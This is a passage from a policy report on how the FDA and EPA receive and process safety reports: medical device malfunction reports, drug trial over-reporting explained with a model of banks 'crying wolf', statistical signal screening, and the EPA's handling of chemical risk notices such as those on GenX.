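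In response, the FDA told the Inspector General that it would have a new reporting system by the end of 2010, according to FDAnews' *CDRH Working on MDR Protocol in Response to OIG Evaluation*. The software would let staff record their follow-up more fully and spot late or incomplete reports more easily.

### Whether to abolish malfunction reports

Manufacturers had good reason to ask why they had to write malfunction reports if the FDA was going to read so few of them. In the 1990s, when malfunctions made up about a third of manufacturers' reports, industry groups had already proposed ending the requirement. They told GAO that the FDA was too overburdened to evaluate malfunctions, that companies already evaluated their own, and that FDA inspectors could see the results on routine visits.

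Shapiro, a lawyer, used the 2009 audit to revive the proposal. He argued that malfunction reports make more serious reports harder to find and cost manufacturers a great deal, partly because companies have to guess whether a fault would be likely to hurt someone if it recurred. The FDA also has inspectors look for malfunctions that companies failed to report, even though it makes little use of the reports it gets. He thought that anyone who wanted to keep the duty should have to prove that the reports could improve safety.

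The FDA's device centre wanted to keep malfunction reports. One of its officials told GAO that without them the agency would learn that a device was dangerous only after it had contributed to a death or serious injury. The offer to let inspectors see companies' own evaluations also had limited value. GAO had found in 1992 that the FDA failed to inspect many makers of medium- and high-risk devices every two years, as the law required, and that its inspections were often poor. Besides, a company mostly sees complaints about its own products. If several companies use the same bad connector, each may see one or two failures and dismiss them.

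Shapiro's evidence shows that the FDA got little out of malfunction reports, but the reports may still have contained useful information. He concedes that the audit treated missing paperwork as evidence that reports went unused, so staff may have used some without recording it. But he is right that a report can't give an early warning unless someone is assigned to read it or software picks up the pattern. His argument is stronger against writing and reading a full account of every malfunction than against telling the FDA how many there were.

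Congress later moved some way towards the industry's position. The FDA Reauthorization Act of 2017 loosened the rules on reporting malfunctions, according to *IG Calls for Detailed Reporting on Medical Device Failures* by the Project On Government Oversight, which campaigns against government waste and misconduct. The group contrasted this with the Inspector General's view that better reporting could help the government identify faulty devices sooner.

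### Summaries that outsiders couldn't see

By then, the FDA had long had a way to receive repetitive reports with less work. Its 1995 rules allowed it to exempt a manufacturer from part of the reporting duty or to change how often the manufacturer reported. From 1997 it used this flexibility for alternative summary reporting. Manufacturers with an exemption sent periodic lists of events that the FDA already understood well, instead of a full report on each. Each entry identified the device and the type of problem but gave no account of what had happened.

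Summary reporting saved work for both manufacturers and the FDA, and probably lost little information about familiar faults. By the thousandth report that a particular wire has snapped, an analyst knows what the fault looks like and mainly needs to know whether it is becoming more common, which a count can show. When the FDA reviewed how it monitored devices already on sale, it listed summary reporting alongside electronic filing as a way to streamline data collection.

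But the lists went into a separate internal database, and the FDA left them out when it opened its main device database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), to the public in 1999. Kaiser Health News, a non-profit newsroom, revealed the scale of the programme in March 2019. In June the FDA ended the programme, revoked all the exemptions and released the old files, which covered 5.7 million incidents.

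From 1999 to 2018, MAUDE gained about 7.7 million device records. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one event can produce several records, but very roughly, outsiders could see a little over half of what manufacturers had told the FDA.

MAUDE, the public database, contained very little about problems with some devices. Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue inside the body, and a stapler that misfires can leave a patient bleeding or an organ leaking. In 2016, fewer than 100 stapler injuries appeared in MAUDE, while nearly 10,000 stapler reports went into the internal database. The internal figure is larger partly because it includes malfunctions that hurt nobody. Even so, a surgeon whose stapler jammed could search MAUDE, find very few similar cases and conclude that the cause was bad luck or poor technique. A hospital choosing between two brands would have lacked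 the same information.

Within government, FDA staff had access to both databases, and the Inspector General used both for the 2009 audit. But the FDA's analysts were short of time, and surgeons were better placed than most people to recognise a recurring fault. By keeping the summaries internal, the FDA lost the help of outside readers who could have done some of its work.

The FDA could probably have published the hidden reports with little work. The law requires it to remove trade secrets and personal details before it publishes a report, which takes time when the report contains a long narrative, but lists of devices and problem codes contain much less to remove.

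Ending the programme solved the secrecy problem, but the volume of reports was still a problem. MAUDE gained about 1.05 million device records in 2018 and 2.9 million in 2025. Some of the increase presumably came from manufacturers who had lost their exemptions and had to file individual reports again, though the FDA's yearly totals don't show how much.

### Late reports and unfinished recalls

Reading reports faster doesn't help when they arrive late. In March 2025 the BMJ, a medical journal, published a study led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis that covered about 4.4 million reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers often reported late, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). The figure in Citeline's *Study: Nearly 30% Of Device Adverse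 Event Reports Don't Meet Deadline* combines late reports with reports that lacked accurate dates, some of which may have been on time.

A fairly small number of companies sent more than half of the late reports. They may be the companies that send the most reports overall, but the FDA could still reduce lateness considerably by pressing a few of them. It did little of this at the time of the 2009 audit. Analysts told the Inspector General that they generally raised lateness only when it was pervasive, and then usually with an informal phone call.

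When a device turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer normally recalls it, which can mean repairing it or removing it from use. The FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them and the FDA in 4%. Manufacturers hear most complaints first and will often act on the same events that they report, so the FDA's low share doesn't necessarily mean that the reporting system fails in its purpose of giving the agency early warning.

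Recalls also generate disclosures that staff often don't read. The FDA asks manufacturers for regular status reports on how many customers they have notified, how many have replied and how many devices have been returned. Officials told GAO that they often don't read these reports or check in person whether customers received the notice and followed it. They have too few staff, so they concentrate on the most serious recalls and on the early stages of each recall. This is probably the right priority, but a hospital that never received the notice may keep using the device, and the status reports are one of the few ways the FDA could find out.

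Staff are also slow to close recalls. The FDA aims to close each one within three months of the manufacturer completing it, but 74% took longer in 2020 to 2024. An earlier GAO audit found that 51% took longer in 2005 to 2009. GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months, so the share that missed the three-month target may be higher than 74%. Even the most dangerous recalls took an average of 263 business days to close. Slow closure probably does less harm than missing a hazard, since the manufacturer says it has finished the recall by then, but trade groups told GAO that patients may avoid a repaired device because its recall is still officially open.

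The FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff and had awarded a contract for a fourth person. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 left the three posts empty, and the contract was cancelled. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they considered the agency's workforce plans obsolete.

The same officials said that the FDA receives and reviews two to four million adverse event reports a year. For most reports, "review" probably means some form of statistical screening, because reading even two million closely, at ten minutes each, would occupy about 185 people full time.

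### One database for every product

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything it regulates. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases. At launch, AEMS covered drugs, vaccines and other biological products, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA said it would add medical devices, along with human food and tobacco products, by the end of May.

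Most of the benefits that the FDA claims are forecasts. It says the old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and it expects to save about $120 million over five years, or nearly two thirds of their running cost. It also expects fewer freedom of information requests, because AEMS will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Device reports would gain less from this change than reports that were published quarterly, since the FDA already updated its downloadable MAUDE files every month.

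The FDA has brought several kinds of report into one searchable system, AEMS, which should help people compare products. It hasn't shown that staff read more reports as a result, or read them sooner. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the old databases had created blind spots in its monitoring, but the launch announcement includes no example of a hazard that AEMS helped staff find.

The FDA's earlier software projects are a reason for caution. In the 1990s the agency promised that MAUDE would replace separate databases and help analysts spot trends across products. MAUDE brought the device reports together, but the 2009 audit found that staff weren't using them systematically. The system promised for the end of 2010 apparently never replaced MAUDE, which still held the device reports when AEMS was launched. Better software can help staff find related reports, but the audits also found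 that the FDA had too few people to read them and didn't adequately record what those people decided.

The FDA also seems to have fallen behind schedule in moving device reports to AEMS. In late July 2026, two months after the deadline, it still said on its download page that MAUDE data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026, though it may have moved the data without updating the page.

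## Safety reports on drugs at the FDA

The FDA receives reports of harm from drugs at two points. During a clinical trial, the company or institution that runs it, called the sponsor, must quickly report certain serious events. After a drug goes on sale, manufacturers, doctors and patients report suspected side effects. FDA staff could in principle read every trial report, but when some of them checked a sample, they found that most of the reports were of little use. There are millions of reports on marketed drugs, so the FDA needs software to find patterns in them.

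### Urgent reports with little in them

A sponsor has to send the FDA an expedited report about an event in a drug trial only if the event meets three conditions. It must be serious, such as a death or a hospital stay. It must be unexpected, meaning that it isn't listed in the brochure of known risks that sponsors give to trial doctors. There must also be some evidence that the drug caused it. The sponsor normally has 15 days to report, or seven in the most serious cases. It also has to notify every doctor taking part, so in a trial at 100 hospitals, a needless report takes up time at all 100 as well as at the FDA.

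Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer drug office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year, or about 70 per working day. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow, Casak and colleagues at the FDA checked a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative. Allowing for sampling error, the true share was probably between 9% and 20%.

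Only 38 of the 160 reports passed all three tests, according to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Sponsors shouldn't have sent most of the reports. One of the auditors, Meredith Chuk, described the faults in a talk covered in Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017). In 54% of the uninformative reports, the event was already on the list of known side effects. In 50%, the sponsor hadn't stated whether it thought the drug had caused the event, and some reports had both faults.

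Another 16 reports passed all three tests but described events that are common in patients with the disease under study. When a man with advanced lung cancer gets pneumonia during a trial, the drug or the cancer may have caused it, and nobody can tell which from his case alone. But if 15 of 500 patients on the drug get pneumonia and only 5 of 500 in the comparison group do, the drug becomes a plausible cause. The sponsor can make that comparison because it holds the records of the whole trial, but an FDA reviewer who receives the 15 cases one by one can't.

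Jarow and colleagues judged whether the reports met the FDA's criteria for filing, which is a slightly different question from whether they could have helped anyone find a hazard. But a reviewer could probably learn little from a single report of a known side effect, or from one in which the sponsor gives no view on the cause.

### Why the 2010 rule didn't work

The FDA had already tried to stop these reports with a rule, published in September 2010, that raised the threshold for filing. One of the rule's goals was to "eliminate uninformative individual case reports", according to *Safety Reporting Meeting Presentation Slides* (2021) from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that works on improving trials and is partly funded by the FDA.

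The rule requires evidence that the drug caused the event, and FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024) lists three examples of what counts:

- a single case of an uncommon event that drugs are well known to cause, such as the severe skin reaction Stevens-Johnson syndrome
- one or more cases of an event that drugs don't usually cause but that is otherwise rare in the patients concerned, such as a torn tendon
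- a pooled analysis showing that an event is more frequent among patients on the drug than in a comparison group.

Sponsors were supposed to comply fully with the rule by September 2011. That December, most of the sponsors that answered a survey still hadn't changed their approach. Jarow and colleagues found that the number of expedited reports per drug under study had, if anything, risen slightly after the rule. According to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. Years after the rule took effect, Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues surveyed sponsors and trial staff about what still stood in the way of compliance (*Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions*, 2017).

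Jarow and colleagues named three main barriers: reporting rules that differ between countries, the risk of legal liability, and unclear thresholds for reporting pooled results. A company that runs one trial in several countries may find it simplest to send every regulator whatever the most demanding one requires. Its lawyers will also prefer to send unnecessary reports rather than risk leaving one out, since a patient who later sues could point to the omission.

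The unclear thresholds made it harder for sponsors to replace reports of single cases with pooled analysis. A sponsor had to decide how large a difference between the drug and control groups justified a report. It also needed someone to check which patients had received the drug, information that many trials conceal until the end to avoid biasing the results. Sponsors could avoid both problems by sending each case to the FDA.

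Some of the unnecessary reports begin with the doctors. They often send sponsors reports of events that they have wrongly classed as serious or wrongly blamed on the drug, according to *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid*, which describes a tool the American Society of Clinical Oncology developed to reduce such mistakes. The sponsor makes the final decision about the cause, and Chuk argued that it is best placed to do so because it can see results from all its trials. But forwarding the report is safer for the sponsor, which would have much more to explain if it overruled the doctor and turned out to be wrong.

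### What the FDA changed afterwards

The FDA began contacting sponsors individually and showing them examples of their own uninformative reports. Chuk said that sponsors who invested in following the rule had cut their reports drastically. She gave no figures, and those sponsors may have been the ones most able to comply. Still, if some sponsors could comply, the rule was workable.

The FDA took much longer to give written advice on the thresholds. It issued a draft in 2021, whose new topics included methods for pooling data, thresholds for reporting and the consequences of revealing who had received the drug, according to Gouge's presentation *NEW Draft Guidance*. The final version, FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), came out in December 2025, 15 years after the rule. It aims to reduce over-reporting by having sponsors plan their safety monitoring in advance and analyse events together,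 according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary by an association for research quality staff.

The FDA has also changed the format of the reports. Sponsors used to send them as PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review and track (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Since April 2026, commercial sponsors have had to submit them as structured data with labelled fields. Software could therefore set aside any report in which the sponsor hasn't assessed the cause. Half of the uninformative reports that Jarow and colleagues found had this fault. It is too early to tell whether either change has reduced the volume of reports.

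### Crying wolf

Over-reporting means filing reports of little value to avoid punishment for failing to file a required one. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) modelled this with banks, which must tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering. Takáts showed that higher fines for missed reports can leave investigators knowing less.

In the model, a bank pays to check a transaction and gets an imperfect indication of whether it is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. If it doesn't file and the government later proves money laundering, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. The bank therefore files whenever

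chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are criminal and that its checks are right 90% of the time. The checks mark 90 criminal transfers as suspicious, but also 990 legitimate ones. A transfer marked suspicious has about an 8% chance of being criminal, and a cleared one has about a 0.1% chance. Each check costs the bank $2, and each report costs it $50. If the bank fails to report a criminal transfer, the government has a 10% chance of discovering it.

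| Invented example: fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports filed | Share of reports that are criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $8,200 | Skips the checks and reports nothing | 0 | None filed |
| About $8,200 to $446,000 | Checks, and reports suspicious transfers | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Above about $446,000 | Checks, but reports everything | 10,000 | 1% |

If the fine is in the middle range, investigators who have time for 500 reports will catch about 42 launderers. If the fine is above $446,000, the bank will report every transfer, because leaving out even one that its checks cleared is too risky. The reports will then include the 10 criminal transfers that the checks missed, but the same investigators will catch only about five launderers because they can't tell which reports to open.

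This example keeps the chance of discovery fixed. In Takáts's full model, the government also decides how hard to investigate, and prosecutions rise with the fine at first and then fall. When banks report everything, the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no fines, and the banks have wasted money on checks and reports. Takáts also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and banks that fail to report them already face a greater chance of discovery.

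The model assumes that a bank can report a transaction or stay silent but can't convey how suspicious the transaction looks, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew at the time. These assumptions fit drug trials less well, because a sponsor can describe a case at length and say how likely it is that the drug was responsible. But in half of the uninformative reports, the sponsor hadn't given a view on the cause, so the FDA learned little more than it would have from a bare report like a bank's. Sponsors and banks also have similar incentives.

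### Evidence from American and European banks

Takáts tested his argument against data from the United States, where banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996, mostly with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's fines for neglecting this duty rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of how much money criminals laundered were stable. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports regardless of whether a transaction was suspicious.

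These trends fit the model but don't prove it. The September 2001 attacks changed what American investigators worked on, so prosecutions might have fallen even if the reports had been excellent. The FinCEN complaint is better evidence about banks' motives, but it doesn't show how many cases investigators missed as a result.

Inspections of Italian banks allow a cleaner comparison. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. It compares inspected banks with similar uninspected ones before and after each inspection. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards, and the increase came mainly from banks that received a reprimand, a fine or some other formal response. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates every report for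 risk, and low-risk and high-risk reports rose to a broadly similar extent. This is evidence against the idea that stricter enforcement generally makes banks cry wolf by filing more reports of little value.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk and only 7% more that they rated low-risk. The intelligence unit's ratings, by contrast, showed no clear improvement in the mix. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to give that impression.

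However, this result doesn't refute Takáts, because pressure also helps at first in his model. The typical Italian bank in the study filed only two reports a quarter, so most of the banks may have been reporting too little. If so, we can't learn much from them about what happens when the pressure is already excessive.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy in 2009 to 2012. They studied a reform that asked banks to use their own judgement about risk, where before they had followed fixed criteria. Its main purpose was to reduce useless reports, but they concluded that false alarms had probably increased and missed cases decreased. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody can directly count laundering that banks failed to notice. The two Italian studies also ask different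 questions. Banks may have filed too many weak reports after the reform, and inspections may still have prompted some of them to find good ones.

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares similar reforms across the United States and Europe. In most countries banks filed more reports and the quality fell, but Dutch banks filed fewer, better ones. Unger and van Waarden attribute this partly to cooperative Dutch enforcement, whereas the United States relies on harsh sanctions and lawsuits. They doubt that a country with a tradition of harsh sanctions could just lower them. Countries differ in many other ways, but the Dutch case suggests that a regulator can reduce over-reporting without abolishing the duty to report.

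### Fees, safe harbours and clearer rules

Takáts proposed three remedies: lower fines, a "safe harbour" in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines for some period, and a fee for each report. The fee charges the bank for some of the burden that each extra report puts on its readers. In the invented example, a $1 million fine makes the bank willing to spend up to about $112 to report a cleared transfer. A $70 fee would raise the cost of reporting from $50 to $120, so the bank would stop reporting cleared transfers. It would still report the suspicious ones, because leaving one out carries an expected fine of more than $8,000. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group without weakening the incentive.

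These remedies follow from the model, and the studies of Italian and other European banks didn't test a fee. A fee seems a poor choice for drug trials because it would apply equally to useful reports, and a sponsor that left out a doubtful case to save money might leave out the one that mattered. A safe harbour seems more promising because sponsors mainly fear being blamed for an omission. The FDA's advice on thresholds works in a similar way, since a sponsor that follows it can show why it didn't report a case. But the advice doesn't bind foreign regulators, and a jury may not find it convincing.

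Judging by the model, the new electronic format may also carry a risk. Takáts warned that technology that makes reporting easier can encourage crying wolf. If a sponsor's software fills in and submits the form automatically, nobody at the company has to consider whether the report is worth sending. Unless the FDA used the structured data to reject or set aside bad reports, it could then end up with more of them.

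### Screening reports on marketed drugs

Reports on marketed drugs and biological products used to go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which the agency has been merging into its new database for all products. FDA staff and companies code each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary, so software can count how often a drug and an event appear together. Drug regulators can then search millions of reports for unusual combinations and focus on reading the reports that contain them.

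One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. To calculate it, software sorts every report in the database into one of four cells:

| | Reports of this event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The ratio is

(a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

The ratio divides the share of this drug's reports that mention the event by the same share for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means the event is as common in reports about this drug as in the rest of the database.

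In a hypothetical database of one million reports, 2,000 concern a new arthritis drug, and 40 of those mention liver failure. Among the other 998,000 reports, 4,990 mention liver failure. Liver failure therefore appears in 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the others, a ratio of 4. If the drug were typical, about 10 of its reports would mention liver failure.

A rule of thumb flags a combination for human review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. The three-report minimum matters because small counts can produce extreme ratios. For a drug with 50 reports in total, a single report of liver failure gives a ratio of about 4. More careful methods move ratios based on few reports closer to 1. A simple version adds half a report to both the actual and the expected number, which lowers the single-report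 ratio from 4 to 2 but the arthritis drug's ratio only from 4 to 3.9. The FDA has long used a more elaborate version of this method.

Even a careful method produces false alarms when it tests so many combinations. If 200,000 combinations have enough reports to test and 1% of them cross the threshold by chance, staff get 2,000 false alarms. If each takes half a day to review, they would occupy more than four full-time reviewers for a year.

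### What can distort the ratio

The same patient can appear in several reports. A doctor may tell both the FDA and the manufacturer, which then files its own report. A journal article about the case can lead to another report. If 15 of the 40 liver failure reports are duplicates, the arthritis drug's ratio drops from 4 to about 2.5. For rarer events, three reports about one patient can be enough to meet the minimum.

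Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper runs a story about the arthritis drug and liver failure, doctors and patients may report cases they would otherwise have ignored. If the liver failure reports doubled to 80, the ratio would rise to almost 8, even if the drug had not harmed anyone else. Publicity about a different drug can have the opposite effect. If a scandal adds 10,000 reports of liver failure from another product, liver failure makes up a larger share of reports in the rest of the database. The arthritis drug's ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the software stops flagging it.

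The database also doesn't record how many people took each drug. Forty cases of liver failure would be alarming among 1,000 patients but possibly unremarkable among ten million. No one knows how many cases went unreported, either. The ratio compares shares of reports, so it can't measure a patient's risk. A trial sponsor can measure that risk because it knows how many people received the drug.

Over-reporting can also hide a signal. Suppose the arthritis drug also causes a harmless rash, and its cautious manufacturer sends in 8,000 reports of it. The 40 liver failures now make up 0.4% of the drug's reports, and the ratio falls to 0.8. The danger to patients hasn't changed, but the software now rates liver failure as slightly less common than normal. An analyst who notices the problem can correct it by leaving out reports of known side effects. Software makes a large volume of reports easier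 to handle, but worthless reports can still distort the results even though no one has to read them.

### After the software flags a combination

When the software flags a combination of drug and illness, a person needs to read the underlying cases. The reviewer checks whether the illness began after the patient started the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether another disease or medicine could explain it. If the reviewer still suspects the drug, the FDA can use medical records or insurance data to find how many people took it, which the reports don't show. The agency can then change the drug's label, issue a warning or restrict its use.

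Reports below the threshold may never reach a reviewer through this route, including the first one or two cases of a new problem, which are often the most valuable. Coding can also split a problem into pieces too small to flag. If two reports are coded as "liver failure", two as "acute liver failure" and two as "jaundice", no term reaches the minimum of three reports, though a doctor who saw all six would probably be worried. Staff can reduce these risks by grouping related terms and by separately reading reports of serious events not listed on a drug's label.

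A 2007 law requires the FDA to screen the database regularly and publish a quarterly list of the potential signals of serious risk it finds. Outsiders can use these lists to follow what the agency does about a signal and how long it takes. But the lists cover only the time after staff recognise a signal, so they can't show how long the first reports had been waiting or which hazards the screening missed.

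## Chemical risk notices at the Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA receives about 550 notices a year from companies that have learned that a chemical may be dangerous. That is roughly two per working day, so its staff could read them all without the statistical screening that the FDA needs for its millions of reports. Volume alone can't explain why the EPA let a backlog of more than 3,000 notices build up before clearing it in 2025.

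### What companies must report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. According to *Toxic Substances*, a history of the Act by the EPA Alumni Association, the duty was a response to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

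A company doesn't need proof before it reports. It considers how serious the effect is and how likely it is to happen, and the more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA told companies that they should consider serious effects, such as tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals, for immediate reporting even if they believe that nobody comes into contact with the chemical.

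The FDA wants drug trial sponsors to weigh the evidence and pool their cases before they report. The EPA tells chemical companies not to do this, because it found that some had wrongly dismissed serious results. This should help the EPA hear about hazards earlier, but its staff have to work out what the notices mean. Notices range from short memos to full laboratory reports, and the EPA (2022) warns that some contain too little information to support a risk assessment.

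Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to look for hazards, so a company that never tests a chemical has little to report. Most notices come from large and medium-sized companies, which can afford testing.

Section 8(e) puts a duty on companies but none on the EPA. Another section of the Act requires the agency to act if it has a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, but a single notice may provide far too little evidence for that conclusion. The EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says that receiving a notice doesn't necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action. It also says that the law doesn't require the agency to publish notices, though the agency has made their contents public for decades.

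Staff are supposed to screen each notice, then decide whether to study it further or refer it to another office. According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, a 2026 filing, this screening doesn't consider other toxicity data on the same chemical or information about exposure. Reviewers can therefore screen every notice correctly and still miss a pattern across notices, unless someone later reviews them together.

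The EPA estimates that each electronic notice takes 7.1 hours of staff time. It received an average of 552 notices a year between 2022 and 2024, so handling them all would take about two full-time employees.

### The 1991 amnesty

By 1991 the EPA had found, in enforcement cases, that some companies were withholding serious findings after assessing the risk themselves. Companies alleged that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the EPA denied. They also complained that its very high penalties discouraged them from checking their old files. The EPA responded with a one-time offer. A company that signed up and audited its files would pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other unreported study, up to $1 million in total.

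These terms gave large companies a reason to send too much. At the lower rate, a company reached the limit with its 167th study and could add any number of others at no extra cost. If it left out a study that the EPA later decided was reportable, it faced the normal penalties. Takáts proposed a fee per report to discourage over-reporting, but a fee can't do that once the filer has reached a cap. Companies also had some reason to send less, because each study counted as an earlier violation if the company broke the rule again.

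The EPA took steps to make the studies easier to handle. Companies had to send each study with a cover letter identifying the chemical and summarising the harmful effect, so they did some of the sorting themselves. In April 1991, the EPA also let companies with many records ask for more time, and urged them to send studies as they found them instead of all at the end (EPA, 1991).

Companies sent in thousands of old studies under the EPA's amnesty, and 123 companies had settled with the agency by 1996. It's much less clear what the agency learned from the studies. Staff were writing status reports on notices at the time, and EPA's 1991 reporting guide indexed them by type of information. But the agency's 2026 account of the amnesty covers only the settlements and the clearer reporting guidance issued in 2003. It mentions no hazard that staff discovered in the studies.

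The EPA was poorly placed to follow up on so many studies. It was reviewing about 100 existing chemicals a year, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), and considered more than 16,000 to be of potential concern. At that pace it would have needed about 160 years to review them all. Even a study that staff read and understood was unlikely to lead to restrictions under the Act. In almost 18 years the EPA had used the Act to regulate only nine chemicals, partly because it had to show with substantial evidence that the benefits of a restriction outweighed the costs. The agency spent several years preparing a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products, but in 1991 a court found that it had too little evidence to do so.

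### GenX

GenX belongs to the PFAS family of industrial chemicals. DuPont introduced it to replace PFOA, another PFAS, which had been found to cause cancers and thyroid disease. The news site The Intercept told the story of the notices about GenX in a November 2021 article, *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2013 | DuPont sent the EPA 16 notices about GenX. They included animal studies that found cancer and reproductive problems. |
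| 2013 | The EPA set up ChemView, a public database, and began adding risk notices to it. |
| 2016 | The Intercept reported on the 16 notices, which were in ChemView. |
| March 2021 | Chemours, which by then made GenX, told the EPA that about 80% of blood samples from workers at a plant outside the US contained one form of the chemical. |
| October 2021 | The EPA published toxicity assessments of two forms of GenX, based largely on DuPont's notices, and found both to be very toxic. |

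Between the first notice and the assessments, GenX got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

The EPA received the notices and logged them well enough for journalists to find them. The problem seems to have been that nobody read them or nobody linked them to other evidence. The Intercept reported that in 2016 the agency appeared to be unaware of DuPont's studies, and an employee told its reporters that many notices "do just get filed away". But one office may have read the notices without passing them to the people responsible for drinking water. The studies described effects on laboratory animals, so someone also had to connect them with evidence that the chemical was reaching a river.

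The press had pointed the studies out by 2016, so lack of awareness can't explain the five years that followed. A toxicity assessment takes time, but *EPA's failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* (Crunden, 2022) reports that when a reporter asked why this one took so long, the EPA didn't say. The assessments did not limit anyone's use of GenX. An EPA official described them as a step towards a health advisory for drinking water.

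Journalists did some of the EPA's work of searching the notices. In 2019 The Intercept searched ChemView again and found notices about 40 other new PFAS compounds, all of which were on the market and still unregulated in 2021. The search showed that a few journalists could find a pattern across the notices, though a notice doesn't prove that the EPA should restrict a chemical.

### The halt in publication

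By the time of that search, the EPA had stopped adding notices to ChemView. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between January 2019 and November 2021. Companies kept sending notices during that period. Two EPA scientists, who spoke to The Intercept anonymously for fear of retaliation, said at least 1,240 had arrived.

The scientists said their colleagues had trouble seeing the notices too. The notices went into the Chemical Information System, an internal database that was hard to search, not the databases that risk assessors used most. The scientists thought that, as a result, little or none of the new information had gone into the EPA's chemical assessments. One of them said the notices were "just going into a black hole" and that staff did not check whether they changed the agency's understanding of a chemical.

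The EPA rejected this account. A spokesperson said that staff promptly reviewed all notices to decide how concerning they were, and that risk assessors routinely used them. The agency later added that cleared staff could open an electronic notice as soon as it arrived, and that the details of each study, such as the species, dose and effect, went into an internal database. The EPA also used results from tested chemicals to predict the effects of new chemicals with similar structures.

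The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the EPA mostly described what staff could do with a notice and the scientists described what usually happened to it. The spokesperson also conceded that the internal system could be "cumbersome", especially for less experienced staff. But the later backlog makes the scientists more believable about whether anyone reviewed every notice promptly.

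EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal* describes how, each year from 2004 to 2016, staff matched incoming notices with chemicals that the agency had reviewed before they went on sale, and checked whether the review had identified the hazard correctly. This is a good way to use notices that require no urgent action, because it shows staff where their predictions go wrong. The EPA kept the results internal, so outsiders couldn't see how often its reviews had been wrong.

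In early January 2022, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents whistleblowers, sued the EPA to obtain the missing notices. It had requested them two months earlier and received no response. PEER said in *EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms* (2022) that the EPA used to share notices with other federal bodies too, including the workplace safety regulator.

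The EPA began posting notices again on 25 January, about three weeks after PEER sued. PEER credited the lawsuit in *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022), while the EPA presented the change as the start of an effort to automate publication. The EPA may already have been working on this, since it had told The Intercept in November that it would try to publish notices as resources allowed, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the work.

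The EPA pointed out that the public could always request notices from its records office. Requests help someone who already suspects a particular chemical, but they're a poor way to find a hazard nobody has heard of.

By November 2022, the EPA (2022) had published more than 3,300 notices from the three-year halt, far more than the scientists' 1,240. The agency didn't explain the difference, but it may have counted follow-up documents separately. It also said it would try to publish new notices within a week.

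### The 2025 clearance

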